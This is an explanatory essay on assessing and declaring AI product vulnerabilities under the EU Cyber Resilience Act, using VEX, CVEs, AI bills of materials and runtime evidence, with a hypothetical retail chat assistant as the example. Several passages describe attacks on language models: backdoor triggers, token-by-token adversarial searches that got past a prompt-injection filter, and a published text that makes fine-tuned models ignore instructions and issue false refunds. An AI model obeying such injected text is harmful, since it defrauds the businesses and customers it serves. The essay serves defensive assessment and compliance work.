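An attacker who doesn't know of a backdoor has to search for a weakness, but the search need not be random. Suppose one particular string of ten tokens makes the assistant reveal order details. Guessing it would take around $10^{47}$ attempts. If the attacker can see whether each change brings the harmful answer closer, they may be able to find the string one token at a time, like opening a combination lock that clicks at every correct digit. Trying all 50,257 tokens in each of the ten positions would take about 500,000 attempts. Real searches are less straightforward, because the effect of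 one token depends on the others. But many different strings may work, and an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes are worth trying.

Reworded attacks got past the PIGuard filter this way, although it had blocked all the fixed ones. A strict limit on the number of messages would not always stop such a search, because Tan and colleagues' attackers ran theirs on a public model.

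The sampling assumption is more reasonable for ACAS Xu. Developers tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and if none had gone wrong, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about two in a million. Other aircraft don't normally choose their course to confuse the network, so the bound would be informative as long as the simulations were realistic. Katz and colleagues still wanted a proof, because a dangerous input could lie between the tested ones.

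If random tests can't represent an attacker, the retailer can hire people or run a program to attack the assistant. If the attack succeeds, the assistant is exploitable by anyone with the same access. A failed attack is much harder to interpret because the result depends on how good the search was.

SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems in the 2026 competition, shows that a failed search for violations can mislead. Its designers hid violations in some of the problems, in places where standard attacks have trouble finding them. α,β-CROWN found violations in 45 problems. SuperSimple, a basic tool that searches using a standard attack called projected gradient descent, found none. Someone who relied on that attack would have wrongly thought all 45 properties were safe.

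The designers chose those problems to defeat such attacks, so a standard search will usually do better than this. But attackers also benefit from hiding weaknesses such as backdoors, and ordinary models can have weaknesses that one method misses and another finds. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the widely used GCG method succeeded against fine-tuned models far less often than their newer method did. A company that tested only with GCG would have seriously underestimated the risk from an attacker with the newer method.

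A report of a failed search is therefore of little use unless it states which version of the model the testers attacked, whether they had its weights, which methods they used, how many attempts they made, and which harms they looked for. With this information, the retailer can at least judge whether a likely attacker would have more access or resources than the testers did.

The retailer can also test the search by having one team plant a weakness in a copy of the model and asking another team, which doesn't know what the weakness is, to find it. If the second team fails, its failure to find anything in the real model is hardly evidence that the model has no weaknesses. If it succeeds, the retailer knows that the search works on weaknesses of that kind, although an attacker may find a different one.

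## Declaring an AI product free of exploitable vulnerabilities

Companies that sell software in the European Union will soon have to judge exploitability even when neither a proof nor a test can settle it. From 11 December 2027, the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require products that contain software to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when manufacturers put them on the market. A manufacturer that launches an AI product with a flawed component will then in effect be claiming that attackers can't use the flaw in that product, whether or not it publishes a VEX statement.

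### What manufacturers must do, and when

The Cyber Resilience Act calls a vulnerability exploitable if it has "the potential to be effectively used by an adversary under practical operational conditions". The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, a draft from March 2026, contrasts such vulnerabilities with ones that can be exploited only in a laboratory or under conditions that don't occur where the product operates.

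Under the draft, a manufacturer knows of an exploitable vulnerability if a prominent public database lists it. The manufacturer may also know because a researcher reported the flaw privately, its own tests found it, or reliable media covered it prominently. A report alone doesn't show that the flaw is exploitable in the product, so the manufacturer has a limited time to investigate.

The requirement applies when a product goes on the market. Under the draft, every copy of a version of downloadable software counts as placed on the market on the day the manufacturer first offers that version. If someone discovers a flaw six months later, the manufacturer can apparently keep selling that version but must deal with the flaw under separate rules on handling vulnerabilities. Those rules apply for at least five years, unless customers are likely to use the product for less time.

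The duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more detail within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the duty includes products already on the market.

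The reporting period starts when an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain that somebody is exploiting the flaw. The EU's reporting platform has no working field for recording that moment, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an article in an independent guide to the Cyber Resilience Act. Manufacturers therefore need their own records to show that they reported in time.

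Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence on components made by others. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must tell its maintainer, and if they write a fix, they must share it. The draft limits this duty to flaws in the component itself. If two harmless tools become dangerous only because a manufacturer combined them, the manufacturer has no maintainer to notify and must solve the problem itself.

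The Commission approved the final guidance on 27 July 2026. Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), an industry response, welcomes greater flexibility in how manufacturers share fixes. Summaries disagree about whether formal adoption is still to come, but the guidance isn't binding in any case. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. (The EU's database of laws marks the Act as changed, though the current consolidated version still carries the original date, 20 November 2024. The guidance left the deadlines as they were.)

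### Hosted services and open models

The Act covers software that customers install. It usually doesn't cover software that runs remotely, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the final guidance. A chatbot that people use only through a browser would therefore generally be exempt. A separate EU directive on network security covers cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies.

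A hosted model can still fall under the Cyber Resilience Act as part of another product if that product's manufacturer developed the hosted software, or had it developed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A phone app whose maker runs its own model on its own servers would probably qualify. If the app uses another company's model service, that service is more likely to be an outside dependency. According to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission Publishes Implementation Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, the Commission's guidance requires due diligence on such dependencies.

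Free and open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially. The Act defines software as computer code, but a file of weights is mostly numbers, so it is unclear whether weights published on their own count as software. If they do, a developer who gives a model away and makes no money from it would generally be exempt, but one who uses the free model to sell other services might not be. The exemption also requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, which some models described as open don't have. The Commission may issue further guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act.

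A manufacturer that builds a free model into its product doesn't become responsible for the model's own compliance, but the product as a whole has to comply. If the model's developer is exempt and never fixes a weakness in it, the manufacturer has to protect its customers another way.

### Two reports about one product

Suppose a company turns the furniture retailer's assistant into a product that other shops install on their own servers. The product contains an open-source inference server and a public model that the company has fine-tuned. The assistant can look up orders and pay small refunds without an employee's approval.

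Two reports arrive a month before the 2028 launch. One is a CVE for the inference server, with a flaw in the code that spreads a model over several machines. Anyone who can connect to that feature's network ports can run code. The other is a study describing a piece of text that makes the public model, and many models fine-tuned from it, ignore their instructions.

The table shows what evidence could support each standard VEX reason for "not affected".

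| VEX reason | Server flaw | Attack on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | None, since the product contains the server | Records showing that the product's model has a different origin, plus a failed test, since attacks can work on unrelated models |
| Vulnerable code not present | An inspection of the shipped files showing that the multi-machine code is gone | None, since there is no code to remove |
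| Vulnerable code not in execution path | A fixed single-machine configuration and a test showing that the feature never starts | None, since every message passes through the weights |
| Adversary cannot control the vulnerable code | A design in which only the product's own processes can connect to the ports | Proof that no outsider's text gets to the model |
| Built-in mitigation | A firewall that the shop's administrator can't change | Ordinary program code that prevents the harm whatever the model writes |

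The manufacturer has several good answers to the server flaw. Removing the multi-machine code is the most durable, because no later change of settings can bring the flaw back. If the code stays in, the manufacturer should test the shipped product as well as read its startup command, because some versions of vLLM seem to have decoded embeddings even without the flag for that feature. If shops can turn the feature on themselves, the manufacturer should install the fixed version or list the product as affected.

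A manufacturer that also sells a multi-machine edition needs to determine separately whether that edition is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. Orrick reports that the final guidance treats variants with different components, configurations or enabled features as distinct products.

The attack on the model takes more work to assess. The manufacturer tries the published text 1,000 times on the finished product, and the model follows it 120 times. The manufacturer can't dismiss the attack as a laboratory result, because any customer can paste the text into a shop's chat window, even if the researchers prepared it on a downloaded copy of the model.

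The next step is to work out what a customer could gain. Suppose ordinary program code restricts the order tool to the logged-in customer's orders. A customer who controls the model still can't see another customer's address, so the manufacturer can cite a built-in mitigation for that harm. It can't do the same for refunds, because the model's output determines who gets one.

VEX allows only one status for each pair of product and vulnerability, so the manufacturer can't mark the product "not affected" for stolen data and "affected" for false refunds. The accurate status is "affected", with text explaining both harms.

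That status creates a problem for the launch. The Act's requirement is risk-based, and under the draft, manufacturers should consider a flaw's severity, exploitability and potential impact. According to Orrick, a manufacturer's own tolerance for risk and the cost of a remedy don't count, which weakens the argument that a false refund of €10 is too minor to delay the product. If the available measures can't adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Here it could remove automatic refunds and have an employee approve each one.

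### A weakness with no identifier, version range or fix

The manufacturer may have trouble publishing even an honest statement about the model. In the May 2026 paper *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues quote a description of VEX as unable to cover vulnerabilities without an identifier. The manufacturer could invent a label for the attack, but its customers' scanners would have nothing to match it with.

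The attack may never get a CVE. According to Zafran, the CVE Program's AI working group usually doesn't assign one to a prompt injection that only gets past a detector, but may assign one to an injection that exposes personal data. A model that sometimes obeys hostile text probably won't qualify until somebody shows a concrete harm in a particular product.

If that happens, the identifier may belong to the product rather than the model, since each downstream product can get its own CVE under the program's rules. Fifty companies that built on the same model could then have fifty CVEs, or one company could have a CVE while the other 49 never get an alert. With a shared identifier for the attack on the base model, all fifty would at least know what to test.

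The lack of a CVE doesn't excuse the manufacturer under the Act, which defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. That definition seems broad enough to include a model's behaviour. A manufacturer whose own test has succeeded 120 times can hardly claim not to know about the vulnerability.

A version range is just as hard to write. The study could list the exact file it tested, but the manufacturer's fine-tuned file wouldn't match it. An advisory could name the original model and warn that models derived from it may be vulnerable, as many were in Tan and colleagues' tests, but each company would still have to measure the attack's success rate on its own version.

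The VEX status "fixed" also has no clear meaning here. More training might reduce the attack's success rate from 12% to 1%, but no standard defines whether that counts as fixed. An attacker who can keep trying would probably still succeed.

It is unclear whether the manufacturer must report the weakness to the model's developer. The draft exempts a company that keeps a separate copy of an open-source component and takes no further updates from the original project. A fine-tuned model arguably qualifies, since a company can't merge a new release of the base model into its own weights as it could with code. The developer would still benefit from hearing about the weakness.

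The deadline for a final report on an actively exploited vulnerability also depends on there being a remedy. If thieves start using the attack to get refunds and the manufacturer has no remedy, the 14-day period doesn't begin. Switching off automatic refunds would probably start it, because under the draft a mitigating measure is enough, even without a correction.

### What an AI bill of materials can show

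The Act requires manufacturers to produce an SBOM covering at least a product's top-level dependencies. An ordinary SBOM lists the inference server and its version, which is what the manufacturer needs to find the CVE. But it may omit the model, or list it only as a file with no history.

An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) adds models and datasets to the components listed in a software bill of materials (SBOM). CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main SBOM formats, have fields for them. A record can include a model's type, the data used to train and test it, and its known limitations and performance. It can also link a fine-tuned model to the one it came from.

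With such a record, the manufacturer's customers could find out that their assistant is derived from the model in the study, even if they couldn't tell from the product's name. The training-data field could be just as useful for tracing a backdoor. If somebody discovered poisoned web pages in a public dataset, people could search AI BOMs to find the models trained on it.

The manufacturer knows what it used for fine-tuning, but its AI BOM can include only what the base model's developer disclosed about pretraining. The AI BOM also doesn't show whether an attack works. It gives a company a reason to run a test, much as an SBOM match is a reason to investigate a CVE.

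### Attaching evidence from a running system

In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) propose adding evidence from the running system to the bill of materials. Their framework has three programs, which they call agents even though the programs follow fixed policies and don't learn. The first records the original software environment. The second tracks which dependencies the system loads and how they change. The third combines this information with vulnerability data and details of the system's defences to write VEX statements. The output uses CSAF, a format for security advisories that became an international standard in 2025.

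The proposal addresses a weakness of current VEX statements, which often give a verdict without evidence. For the server flaw, the manufacturer could attach a signed record showing that the multi-machine feature was off and its ports were closed. A shop could check its own installation against the record to see whether a setting had changed.

The evaluation is less relevant to exploitability than the proposal is. The team ran the framework on data-analysis tasks and compared it with ReproZip, SciUnit and ProvStore, which record or repeat computations but do not scan for vulnerabilities. They report that the framework captured dependencies better and interpreted vulnerabilities more consistently, but consistent interpretations can still be wrong.

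Their May paper tests exploitability more directly, using about 10,000 component entries in synthetic AI systems of 50 to 5,000 components each. The framework had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.92, so it missed about one in 12 flaws that counted as exploitable. It produced up to 42% fewer false alarms than comparing version numbers did. Adding AI BOM data changed the verdict in 31% of cases involving AI-specific components.

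These figures show that the framework can work on systems its developers built. The developers describe them as evidence of feasibility, not proof of accuracy in real deployments. The framework's reduction in false alarms is also not obviously better than that of existing methods. Call-graph analysis removed 61.9% of false alarms in Zhou and colleagues' case study, though the two tests used different material.

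Runtime logs are also poor evidence that code can never run, because they only show what happened during the recording period. Better engineering won't remove this limit. If no customer uploaded a photograph in the old format during a month of monitoring, the retailer's old image decoder would look unused, but an attacker could trigger it the next day. Logs are good evidence for facts such as which settings are on.

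Logs help even less with the attack on the model. A log can confirm which weights the product loaded and which tools it could use, but the product always uses its weights. The manufacturer would still have to attack the product to find out how often the model obeys the attacker.

### Adding consequences to VEX

Devashri Datta, an independent researcher, has proposed AIVEX, an extension to CycloneDX's version of VEX. SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model* describes it alongside SRIL, a method for deciding what to enter in its new fields. An analyst records whether the component has a safety-critical function, which stage of an AI system's life the flaw affects, how serious the real consequences would be, and how the deployment changes exploitability. AIVEX puts the answers in machine-readable form, with fields for a model's origin and the kind of attack it faces. It can then recommend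 fixing the flaw now, deferring the fix or monitoring the flaw.

SecurityWeek gives the example of a critical flaw (scored 9.8) in an office dashboard and a moderate one (scored 5.2) in a delivery robot's sensor software. A team that fixes flaws in order of score would fix the dashboard first, although the robot could injure somebody.

The example is persuasive about published scores, but a company can already recalculate a CVSS score for its own environment. AIVEX would let other people's software read the reasons, which a single number can't convey. The manufacturer could also use it to record that its model came from the model in the study.

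AIVEX doesn't solve the manufacturer's main problems. Somebody still has to judge whether the attack works and how bad the result would be, and SecurityWeek notes that a team has to do this by hand. A supplier that doesn't know whether its component will end up in an office or a robot can't fill in the most important fields.

SecurityWeek reports no test of whether AIVEX helps teams make better decisions. Datta told the outlet that the software company Flexera was about to ship SRIL to its customers, that another supplier, Anchore, was working on it, and that the CycloneDX working group was considering AIVEX. Even if all this is right, adoption would show interest in the idea but would not show that it works.

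### Who should make the declaration

The Act leaves most of the work of interpreting the evidence to the manufacturer. Most products don't need an outside assessment before sale. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* explains that manufacturers may assess their own products unless the main function falls into a category that the Act lists as important or critical. There was also no officially recognised standard to measure products against when the guidance appeared in July 2026.

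The case for self-declaration is strong when exploitability depends on code. The manufacturer has the source code, knows how it built the product and can remove a function or test a fix. If 500 shops use the assistant, the manufacturer can analyze the server flaw well once, so the shops don't each have to do their own analysis, which most of them couldn't.

A manufacturer that admits its product is affected may lose sales and have to write an update. If it declares the product "not affected", it avoids both unless somebody proves it wrong. It may even prefer not to test its model, since a successful attack in its own laboratory would make the weakness known. The Act partly counters this by requiring regular tests. Orrick reports that repeating the same tests isn't enough, because manufacturers have to consider whether new threats call for different ones. Authorities may still find it hard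 to tell a weak test from a strong one, particularly when a model is being tested.

Shops know things about their own setup that the manufacturer doesn't, because they decide who can connect to the server, which tools to add and how large an automatic refund can be. For example, a shop that connects a web-page reader to the assistant may let an attacker steal order details in a way the manufacturer never assessed.

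Shops also have reasons to play down a problem. Taking the assistant offline loses business, and an investigation might reveal that the shop's own change caused the problem. A "not affected" statement from the manufacturer gives a busy administrator a reason to stop looking.

It would be better for the manufacturer to publish the conditions behind its verdict and for each shop to confirm that they hold. For the server flaw, the published statement might require a single-machine installation with certain ports closed. For the model, it would list the tools the manufacturer tested, the refund limit, how many attacks the manufacturer tried, and how many succeeded. Signed runtime records could automate much of the checking, and this may be their best use.

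Larger customers can also ask for the evidence. Thomas Murray advises buyers not to rely on a supplier's declaration alone but to check it against the EU's vulnerability database. That would help with the server flaw, but an attack with no identifier may not appear in the database. To check the model, a buyer would have to ask for the test results or run the attack itself.

The manufacturer also depends on the shops' cooperation to meet its reporting duty, because the assistant runs on their servers and the manufacturer may not see an attack. A shop that notices a series of strange refunds might blame ordinary fraud and never mention the chat messages that came before them. The contract should require shops to keep those messages for a reasonable time, as far as privacy law allows, and to report suspicious ones promptly. The manufacturer's 24-hour reporting deadline starts running only when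 it has enough information to be reasonably certain that somebody is exploiting the product.
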